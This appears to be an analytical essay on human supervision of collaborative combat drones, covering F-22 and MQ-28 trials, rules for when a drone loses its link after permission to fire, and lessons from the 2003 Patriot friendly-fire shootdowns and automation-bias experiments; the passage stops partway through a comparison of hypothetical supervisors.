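In early October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A drone from the cockpit for the first time. The Air Force plans to pair CCAs with the F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, before any other aircraft. In *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, 曾 (2026) reports for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk that the two jets took off from Edwards Air Force Base and met in the air, where the pilot sent the drone updated mission plans over a tactical data link. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force's description of the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives" to a single drone. The drone's software turned these directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, so the pilot decided what the drone should do next without having to fly it.

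The source does not identify the cockpit interface but describes tablets as an interim solution while Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, develops dedicated controls. Earlier trials with the MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone used as a stand-in for a CCA, suggest what the pilot may have used. In one trial, an F-22 pilot used a tablet that communicated with the drone through a new computing module in the fighter, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* lists the orders a pilot could send: carry out a tactical manoeuvre, adjust the route's waypoints, fly a combat air patrol, or engage an airborne threat.

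These orders leave very different amounts to the software. A pilot who moves a waypoint decides where the drone will go, while one who orders a patrol chooses the area and leaves the path through it to the software. An order to engage a threat presumably identifies the target, but the software may still choose the route, the firing range, the moment of launch and the number of missiles. It may also have to respond if a second aircraft appears next to the target. Choosing the route is mostly a matter of flying, but the pilot might no longer want the attack once a second aircraft is there, and the drone will check with the pilot only if its designers have programmed it to.

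"Simulated combat tasks" could mean anything from a mock missile launch to a turn towards an imaginary enemy. Whatever the tasks were, the October flight is good evidence that a fighter pilot can send orders to a CCA in the air and that the drone will act on them. It is much weaker evidence about supervision in combat, because the pilot was supervising only one drone and faced no real enemy.

### The operators who write the tactics

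The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, took part in the F-22 test. While CCAs are still in development, the unit works out how squadrons should use them. In April 2026 it ran an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Jensen says every sortie had a warfighter at the controls, "not an engineer or test pilot". Janes reports that the unit's members loaded and unloaded weapons, uploaded mission plans, started the automatic taxi and take-off, and gave the drone tasks in flight.

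Engineers and test pilots know what each control is supposed to do, so an operational pilot in a hurry is more likely than they are to misread a symbol or give an order that another pilot would understand but the software can't interpret. Finding these problems with a few prototypes is much cheaper than finding them with 150 production aircraft.

The unit writes the first tactics and procedures for CCAs and works alongside the officials who buy them, so its complaints can in principle change what the Air Force asks manufacturers to build. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs fighter acquisition, described a "tight feedback loop" between the two groups. He gave no example of an interface or requirement that had changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell how much influence the operators have.

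Helfrich also said that an 85 per cent solution in a warfighter's hands today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. This is sensible advice about a drone's range or refuelling time, but not about the authority to fire, because a drone that obeyed orders to break off an attack only 85 per cent of the time would be unacceptable.

The next step is Exercise Emerald Flag, which a Florida test wing has led since 2020 and which usually focuses on the networks that connect aircraft. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida to take part in what is the first large exercise for either type. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that the exercise would include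 the first live demonstration of the whole chain of CCA operations, and that CCAs would join stealth fighters and older jets in an offensive mission for the first time.

Bartlett hoped the exercise would build trust in CCAs, but he also wanted to check basic functions, asking, "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" The answer depends on more than the electronics. A pilot may press the button to mean "watch this aircraft" while the software treats it as an order to attack. A test with one drone and one imaginary enemy might never reveal the misunderstanding. It is more likely to show up in a crowded sky, where the pilot has several contacts to mark and different plans for each.

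By early December 2026 the Air Force had published no results from the exercise. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it would not comment on test plans or desired outcomes beforehand and would give only "limited details" afterwards. Even a few figures would help, such as how long pilots took to answer the drones and how often a drone misinterpreted an order.

### How many drones can one pilot direct?

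*Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports remarks by Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition headquarters, at a conference on simulation and training on 1 December 2026. Cropsey said that the mental load on operators in general was already "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything the Air Force needs in real time. CCAs would add data from many more sensors. Once the Air Force connected them all, he said, it would risk "drowning people in the data" unless it took care.

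A year earlier, after an F-22 pilot directed a drone from the cockpit in a flight out of Nellis, Lockheed Martin (2025) promoted the idea of single-seat fighters commanding drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". Cropsey's doubts deserve more weight than the company's confidence, because a manufacturer has an interest in praising its own interface, while Cropsey's job is to get such equipment into service.

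The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one pilot to manage. Trevithick cites past proposals of between three and eight for each crewed fighter, but these are not findings. The flights offer little evidence, because the F-22 pilot in October directed only one drone. Everyone in Scielzo and Lin's simulator experiment directed four, so its results can't show at what number performance would start to collapse.

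A simple calculation shows why the limit may be lower than it looks. Suppose each drone needs one decision from the pilot every minute, at a random moment, and each decision takes 10 seconds. The pilot can spare half of every minute for the drones and needs the other half to fly and fight. On average, then, there is time for three drones. But if $n$ drones each ask at a random moment within $T$ seconds, and each decision takes $t$ seconds, the chance that at least two requests overlap is

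$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{(n-1)\,t}{T}\right)^{n}.$$

| Drones | Seconds per decision | Share of the pilot's time | Chance of an overlap each minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 33% | 31% |
| 3 | 10 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 5 | 25% | 42% |
| 6 | 5 | 50% | 96% |

With three drones, the pilot has enough time overall to handle their requests, but in most minutes faces two at once. One drone then has to wait, or the pilot has to rush. Real requests would probably bunch together even more, because all the drones are likely to send requests at about the same time when an enemy formation arrives.

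In the last two rows, a better interface halves the time per decision. If the pilot still has three drones, overlaps become much rarer. If the Air Force uses the saved time to give the pilot six drones, the average workload returns to its earlier level, and overlaps are more common than in any earlier row. Whether a better interface helps the pilot's judgement therefore depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to assign more drones.

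### Simpler screens, more autonomy or another person

Cropsey's own remedy is a simple interface, which he compared to a phone that is very complex inside but responds to a touch. He thinks the decision about what to shoot should be "largely intuitive" for someone in the heat of battle.

A simple display is surely right for most orders. A pilot who wants a drone to patrol an area should be able to draw the area on a screen without directing each turn. A decision to fire is different, because a simple display leaves out information the pilot may need. When software combines data from a dozen sensors into a single red symbol, it has already marked the aircraft as hostile. The pilot can't see, for example, that eleven of the sensors detected an aircraft and only one identified it, or that the identification is two minutes old. An intuitive decision based on that symbol will be quick and usually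 correct, but the display gives the pilot no reason to hesitate in the rare case where the symbol is wrong.

Designers could deal with this by letting pilots give routine orders with one touch but showing them more information before they approve a request to fire. The interface would show where the target identification came from, how old it is, and the strongest reason to doubt it. Reading this would take several seconds when time is short, but simplifying everything else would help to make up for the delay.

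Drones with more autonomy make fewer requests. If they can keep formation, monitor their fuel and avoid each other without help, the pilot is interrupted less and has more time for the remaining decisions. But the pilot may then hear from a drone mainly when it requests permission to fire, and will have missed what led up to the request, much like a Gripen pilot who looks back at the display only for a firing cue. With two more drones waiting, the pilot would be even more tempted to approve the shot without checking it.

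The Air Force could go further and let the drones fire without a pilot's approval. This would eliminate the queue of requests, but the human decision would then be made earlier, when someone launched the drones and set their limits. The pilot's workload would fall mainly because the pilot would no longer judge each request to fire.

A second crew member is the only remedy that adds human attention. The F-22 and F-35, which will command CCAs first, have only one seat, so neither can carry one. D'Urso mentions that the Air Force is also considering the two-seat F-15E and F-15EX for this role. The extra person could also work from a radar aircraft or a console on the ground.

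How much a second person improves judgement depends on what that person knows. If the pilot and the second person each independently caught 80 per cent of mistaken requests to fire, together they would miss only 4 per cent, because both would have to miss the same mistake. But if both look at the same red symbol, they are likely to be wrong together. If the second person confirms whatever the pilot decides, the pair will do no better than the pilot alone. The two would also need time to talk, and they would have to settle in advance who can approve a shot. A sensible rule might let only one of them approve it but allow either to stop it.

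### Who fired the Ghost Bat's missile?

Australia tried a similar division of labour on 8 December 2025. An MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone wingman that Boeing developed for the Royal Australian Air Force, fired an AIM-120 radar-guided missile over the Woomera range in South Australia. The missile destroyed an uncrewed Phoenix Jet target aircraft, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025).

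ASDNews' *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2025) gives Boeing's account of the firing. The drone took off separately from the two crewed aircraft in the trial, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the drone in flight and oversaw its safety and the engagement. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the drone, provided sensor coverage, and identified and tracked the target. All three aircraft shared the data. The drone then adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

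The Super Hornet found the target, someone aboard the E-7A approved the attack, and the drone launched the missile. Boeing's summary gives more detail than most militaries reveal about such a test, but it does not specify what triggered the launch. The E-7A operator may have sent a command that released the missile at once, or may have given permission and left the drone's software to fire when it judged the shot to be good. In the second case, the software chose the moment of firing, and the situation could have changed between the approval and the launch. The summary also does not specify how long that interval lasted or whether the operator could have withdrawn permission during it.

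The three aircraft also relied on a single identification of the target. If the Super Hornet had been wrong, it would have passed the error to the other two. The E-7A's own powerful radar could have confirmed that something was there, but identifying whose aircraft it was would have been harder. This mattered little at Woomera, where everyone presumably knew what the target was. In a war, the E-7A operator would need some way to question the identification, such as a voice call to the Super Hornet's crew.

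Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet-powered combat drone, also shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile in 2025. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, groups it with the Australian shot as a similar test. The two are similar in engineering terms, but comparing human control requires knowing whether the Kizilelma found the target with its own sensors or received its location from a crewed aircraft, and who gave permission to fire. The destruction of the target is evidence that the weapon works, but it doesn't establish either of these facts.

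The two American CCAs fired their first missiles in 2026, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. Both fired real missiles at digital targets over the Mojave Desert, so nobody had to find or identify a real enemy aircraft.

In TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026), an Anduril executive says that for the July shot the Lattice software took in a target track and an operator then tasked the aircraft with attacking it. Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* reports the Air Force's statement that the aircraft ran the complete firing sequence after a person had authorised it. A summary in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Combined Test Force* refers to "human oversight for weapon release", which is looser because a person can oversee a release without having approved it.

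The November shot was more technically novel because the YFQ-42A launched its missile from an internal bay, which helps the aircraft stay hidden from radar. Rogoway quotes the Air Force on earlier flights, in which testers checked the data link between aircraft and weapon and made sure the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. But neither Rogoway nor DefenseScoop reports who approved the shot, where that person was, or what the software decided afterwards. General Atomics declined to discuss the lessons of the test.

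| | MQ-28, December 2025 | YFQ-44A, July 2026 | YFQ-42A, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Uncrewed target aircraft | Digital | Digital |
| Source of the target track | F/A-18F | Unspecified; Lattice received it | Unspecified |
| Who approved the shot | Someone aboard the E-7A | An operator | Unspecified |
| What the drone did | Took up position and fired | Ran the firing sequence after approval | Fired from its internal bay |

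The Australian test is the most informative about a human kill chain, because a crewed aircraft tracked a real object and a person in another aircraft approved the attack. The American tests are good evidence that the aircraft can release a missile safely on command, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether a supervisor can tell a good request to fire from a bad one, because no supervisor had to make that judgement.

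### When the link fails after permission

Suppose an F-22 pilot permits a drone to attack a contact, and the drone needs 50 seconds to reach a firing position. After 10 seconds, enemy jamming cuts the link. After 25 seconds, another fighter reports that the contact is a friendly aircraft with a faulty identification beacon. The pilot now wants to cancel the attack but cannot signal the drone.

This can happen even to a drone with a person in the loop, if the person approves an attack and then loses the ability to cancel it. The Air Force does not appear to have published what a CCA would do in that case. The main options for its designers are to have it abort the mission and fly home, stay in the area but hold fire, or continue the attack within limits people set beforehand.

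| | The contact is still hostile | The contact proves to be friendly | The contact is attacking the F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | The contact escapes | It survives | The F-22 fights alone |
| Hold fire | The contact escapes unless the link returns | It survives | The drone can distract the enemy but not shoot |
| Continue within limits | The drone attacks | The drone attacks unless a limit prevents it | The drone attacks |

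Having a drone abort when it loses its link to the pilot is the easiest rule to test and explain, but also the easiest to exploit. An enemy who knows the rule can use a jammer to send home every drone in range, and an air force that has bought 500 drones will not tolerate that for long.

A drone that holds fire after losing its link can still watch the enemy, draw attention away from the crewed jet and wait for the link to return. Designers have to decide whether the pilot's earlier permission to fire still applies when it does. If the drone attacks as soon as it reconnects, it may be acting on a decision that is several minutes out of date. It would be safer to make the drone request permission again, even though this adds one more request to the pilot's queue.

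Continuing preserves the pilot's decision when the enemy is jamming, and preserves the pilot's mistakes as well. How bad this is depends largely on the age of the permission. Suppose pilots would withdraw 2 per cent of their permissions within a minute because they had learned something new, and that they go on doing so at the same rate. The chance that a permission is one the pilot would have withdrawn is then

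$$1-0.98^{m}$$

after $m$ minutes. It is about 1 per cent after 30 seconds and 18 per cent after ten minutes. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds for any steady rate. A permission that lasts long enough to finish one attack is very different from one that lasts for the rest of the mission.

An expiry time also ends the drone's permission to fire without relying on a message getting through. If the pilot sends a cancellation and hears nothing back, the pilot can't tell whether the drone missed it or its reply was lost. Sending more confirmations doesn't help, because the last one may always go missing. If the permission lasts 60 seconds and both aircraft have accurate clocks, the pilot knows that the drone will not fire after that, and can warn friendly aircraft to keep away until then.

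A time limit on the permission to fire is not enough by itself, because the drone may lose the contact and then detect a different aircraft. An aircraft flying at 600 miles per hour covers five miles in 30 seconds. If the drone loses track of it for that long, it could be anywhere in a circle of almost 80 square miles, and the first aircraft the drone detects there may be someone else's. The permission should therefore also end if the drone loses track of the contact. Other limits could restrict the attack to a certain area, allow only one missile, or forbid a launch when another aircraft is close to the target.

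None of these limits would have saved the friendly aircraft in the example. It stayed in the right place, the drone never lost track of it, and the drone was ready to fire before the permission expired. The limits confine the drone to the attack the pilot approved, but they can't detect that the approval was a mistake. To stop the attack, the drone would need new information, such as a short cease-fire order sent over a second link that was harder to jam and reserved for that purpose.

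The choice also changes after launch, because the drone can no longer hold fire and flying home may make matters worse. An AIM-120 normally receives updates from the aircraft that launched it, then searches for the target with its own small radar. If the drone turned away and stopped sending updates, the missile could arrive in the wrong place and find another aircraft there. The safest course is probably for the drone to keep guiding the missile unless it can destroy the missile or steer it clear.

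One rule is unlikely to suit every mission. Over open sea in a declared war, with no airliners nearby, a commander could reasonably let a drone finish an attack that has 20 seconds left. Near a busy air route, the same commander should make it hold fire. The pilot might also attach a rule to each permission, choosing a stricter one when the identification is doubtful. But each choice the pilot has to make in the air adds to the workload, so commanders will probably make most of them before take-off.

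Testers can examine all of this safely with digital targets, as in the Mojave shots. They could cut the link at different moments after the pilot has given permission to fire. In some runs, they would then tell the pilot that the target was friendly and record whether the drone fired anyway. They could also record how many pilots, once told, correctly predicted what their drone would do.

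## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: when supervisors defer to the machine

The published tests of drone wingmen have not required a pilot to refuse a mistaken request to fire. US Army air-defence crews faced that problem in the first two weeks of the Iraq war. They operated Patriot, a ground-based system that uses radar to detect and classify approaching aircraft and missiles, and fires missiles to intercept them. People were supervising the system when it shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen in total.

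### A weapon with two modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is only on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist whose work on Patriot dates back to the 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States briefly deployed that decade. Safeguard's designers could tolerate a high risk of error because they were preparing for nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace as enemy missiles and the software can easily misread an unusual flight path.

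When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to direct each step of an engagement. Hawley recalls that the Army came out of the war overconfident about the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known dangers of automation, but it had no effect. An investigator who worked on the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

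### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the two men who died as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

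The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The software had classified the aircraft partly by its flight profile. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

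Identification also failed. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which automatically answers a radio challenge. The battery challenged the Tornado in Mode 4, the encrypted version, and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The ground crew had tested it before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Aircraft without a working IFF had a procedure to follow, but the airmen had no reason to use it.

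The battery could not use Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft carried in Iraq, because it had not loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may not have mattered that night, since a transponder without power would probably not have replied in either mode.

The crew had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It also could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry thought that a wider view would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

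According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the first radar contact and the missile warning. The crew might have had time to ask a question over the relay in a minute, but almost certainly not in ten seconds.

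US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed both the rules themselves and the crew's training among eight contributory factors. The training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

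### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Some units improvised a veto by leaving the software in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what happened next. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that it was the missile's target. The two batteries and the command centre became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. The command centre then ordered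 the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley's 2017 account differs on two points. Hawley writes that the radar had produced a false missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. He also says that when the officer in charge at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", the officer meant only to prepare, not to launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher that became ready fired by itself. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18 instead.

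According to Central Command, the operators misidentified an aircraft and decided to attack it. According to Hawley, they believed a false missile track was real and then released a weapon by accident, because the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. If Hawley is right, a working transponder on the jet might not have helped, since the false track was not the jet. The summary does not explain how the operators confused a plane with a much faster missile, so it cannot settle which account is right. But Hawley worked on the Army's human-factors review of the shootdowns, and his account explains why nobody noticed that the target was flying too slowly for a missile.

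### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and the Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at roughly 4,000 to one.

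With a ratio like that, a very accurate classifier can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that Patriot recognises every real missile and mistakes a share $f$ of friendly flights for missiles. The chance that an alarm is real is then

$$P(\text{missile}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{9}{9+41{,}000f}.$$

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
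|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |

If a system classified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly, more than four in five of its alarms would still be false. The last row matches the results of the war if the two shootdowns were the only false alarms. Hawley gives the corresponding share of errors, as two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 per cent, were of friendly aircraft. There may have been other false alarms that crews caught or that disappeared in time. The Board also noted that some 60 Patriot fire units could each observe the same aircraft, which brings the number of possible observations into the millions. Two fatal errors in two million observations, for example, would be a rate of one in a million.

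The figures are even worse for anti-radiation missile alarms, the kind that led a Patriot unit to shoot down the Tornado and kill its crew. All nine genuine engagements were against ballistic missiles. The only target that a US Patriot unit engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the campaign was the Tornado, which had been misclassified.

A crew may be right to fire on an alarm that has an 18 per cent chance of being real. Firing is the better choice if failing to stop a missile is more than 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads, and some would have accepted that trade-off. The crew needs more evidence, which can raise or lower the 18 per cent before anyone has to decide whether to fire.

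The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the situation. Suppose ten friendly aircraft are in view and another radar has just confirmed that a missile is heading for the battery. With the same error rate of one in 1,000, an alarm has about a 99 per cent chance of being real. A supervisor who knows only the classifier's output cannot tell this alarm from one on a quiet night with a hundred aircraft flying home.

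### What would have exposed the mistakes

In the Tornado shootdown, checking for an IFF reply largely repeated a test that Patriot's software had already made, because the software used the lack of a reply as one of its reasons for classifying something as a hostile missile. If the software misclassifies one friendly flight in 1,000 after taking the silence into account, an operator who then notices the silence has learned nothing new, and the chance that the alarm is real is still 18 per cent. An operator who treats the silence as fresh evidence will be far too confident in the alarm. Challenging the aircraft again doesn't help either, because a dead transponder fails to reply every time.

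The second battery near Karbala gave the operators unwarranted confidence in the same way. They acted as though the two batteries' errors were independent. If that were true and each battery misclassified one flight in 1,000, both would misclassify the same flight only once in a million, and an alarm from both would have a 99.5 per cent chance of being real. But if the same interference or odd flight path caused both errors, the second alarm would add almost no information and the chance would stay near 18 per cent.

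An air controller who had tracked the Tornado from Iraq could have recognised it without a transponder signal. A published return route that avoided the batteries, or an agreed corridor in which they held fire, would also have protected it without a working transponder. The Defense Science Board recommended such safe corridors, and the British inquiry found that the planners of the return routes had not considered the Patriot batteries' locations. The officer who reviewed that inquiry also wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, so that its crew would discover any fault before encountering a missile battery.

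The Defense Science Board found that the connections for sharing such evidence between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were "simply not there". It also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Crews should therefore have treated an unanswered challenge as weaker evidence of an enemy, but they could have known to do so only if someone had told them how often friendly transponders failed.

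### How supervisors lose the skill to supervise

Patriot crews had very little opportunity to learn from false alarms. If only two serious ones occurred across 60 fire units during the whole campaign, a typical crew had about a one in 30 chance of facing one. Everything else it saw would have confirmed that the system was right.

Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through long, uneventful periods. A person who has only been watching is slower to notice a problem and to take control. Over months and years, operators who rarely do the work by hand also lose the ability to do it. Pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls have the same problem.

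The Army added to these difficulties after the 1991 war by putting less experienced people in the crews and cutting their training. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the people who would have to spot the errors. The Army's own board of inquiry complained that training had emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", so a crew could pass every drill without ever having practised questioning the display.

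In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley distinguishes training from expertise, which he defines as the ability to think critically about a situation that no drill covers. According to research he cites, reaching even a basic professional level takes several years of full-time work, but the Army's personnel system kept moving people to other jobs before they got there. His team ran a demonstration course in which Patriot operators practised difficult cases under expert instructors. He reports positive results but gives no figures. Afterwards, units found it easier to buy training equipment, but the Army did little to change how they taught.

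Later tests suggest that new equipment was not enough to solve the problem. In 2006 the Army tested a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults from the war, and Hawley found that crews still shot at friendly aircraft far too often. He was still seeing such incidents a decade later, mostly when a test departed from its script. Hawley had warned the Army and designed some of the remedies, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it should have listened. But the Army's board and the Defense Science Board made the same criticisms, and other observers also saw the failures in the later tests.

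### Experiments on automation bias

Accident investigators know the outcome, so they can easily conclude that every decision leading to it showed too much trust in the machine. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance when the machine will be wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by looking at its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive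 testing and training" or was still being tested.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random and each question had two possible answers, it should have contradicted a participant's first answer about half the time. If hardly anyone switched when the advice agreed with them, participants switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

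People's willingness to follow an AI seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and fall with a lot. Those with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Other effects were modest. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7 points. Each extra practice round that a participant got right lowered it by 1.1 points.

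The advice was sometimes correct, so switching was not always a mistake. It was also reasonable for many participants. On average, participants answered 2.65 of the five practice rounds correctly, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who can barely do the task has no good reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. Patriot crews were much better trained, so the experiment is better evidence of how people treat advice when they are unsure than of how often air-defence operators would switch.

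In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

| | Matched civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
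| Changed it when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates, 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. On either set of figures, the cadets switched about 40 per cent less often than the civilians. Distrust of AI alone does not explain this, because the cadets' general trust in AI was about the same as the civilians' and they followed the AI and the human analyst at nearly the same rate.

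A warning that the adviser was still being tested nearly halved the cadets' switching but barely changed the civilians'. This is the best sign in either experiment that a warning can help, at least with people who know what testing is for. The warning did not necessarily improve the cadets' answers, because the researchers assigned warnings without regard to whether the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets' skill at the task is at least as likely an explanation, because they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and so had much better grounds for keeping their first answer. The switching rates in the table do not adjust for this. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part three years earlier. To isolate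 the effect of training, researchers would have to give it to a random half of a group of cadets and compare the two halves.

Better machines may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. They also cite research in which the most effective designs made people check the output themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Immediate feedback probably helped participants in Scielzo and Lin's simulator resist bad recommendations, but Patriot crews in 2003 could not expect regular corrections.

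### The strike on Minab

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 raises the question of human checking at an earlier stage, when software helps people select targets. Nobody has reported that an autonomous weapon was involved. At least 123 children died, according to Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. Jagran (2026), a Hindi-language news outlet, puts the total above 150. Accounts of the cause rest largely on US officials describing an internal Pentagon inquiry. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays their claim that the target data still listed the site as military, although satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst reportedly recorded the change in 2019, in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. AI's role is disputed. The officials say that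 some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. It is still unclear how carefully anyone checked the target before the strike. By 20 September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

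### What a veto is worth

People often cite the shootdowns as a reason to give operators more control. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement in Patriot's decisions, and the Army later added Weapon Safe, which requires operators' explicit consent before the system engages. Weapon Safe replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. The Tornado case supports giving operators more control, because the missile warning would probably have disappeared if the Patriot crew had held fire for a while.

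Hawley also argues against relying on a veto. He writes that officials and developers were satisfied that Patriot was under "positive human control" even when this meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar argument to Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not ensure control if AI leaves people less time to intervene.

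Whether a veto helps depends on how much more often the supervisor uses it on false alarms than on real ones. Three hypothetical supervisors can be compared using the 41 false alarms and nine real missiles from the second row of the earlier table. The first has independent information and vetoes 90 per cent of false alarms and 2 per cent of real ones. The second has no independent information and vetoes half of all alarms at random. The third trusts the system and vetoes 2 per cent of all alarms.

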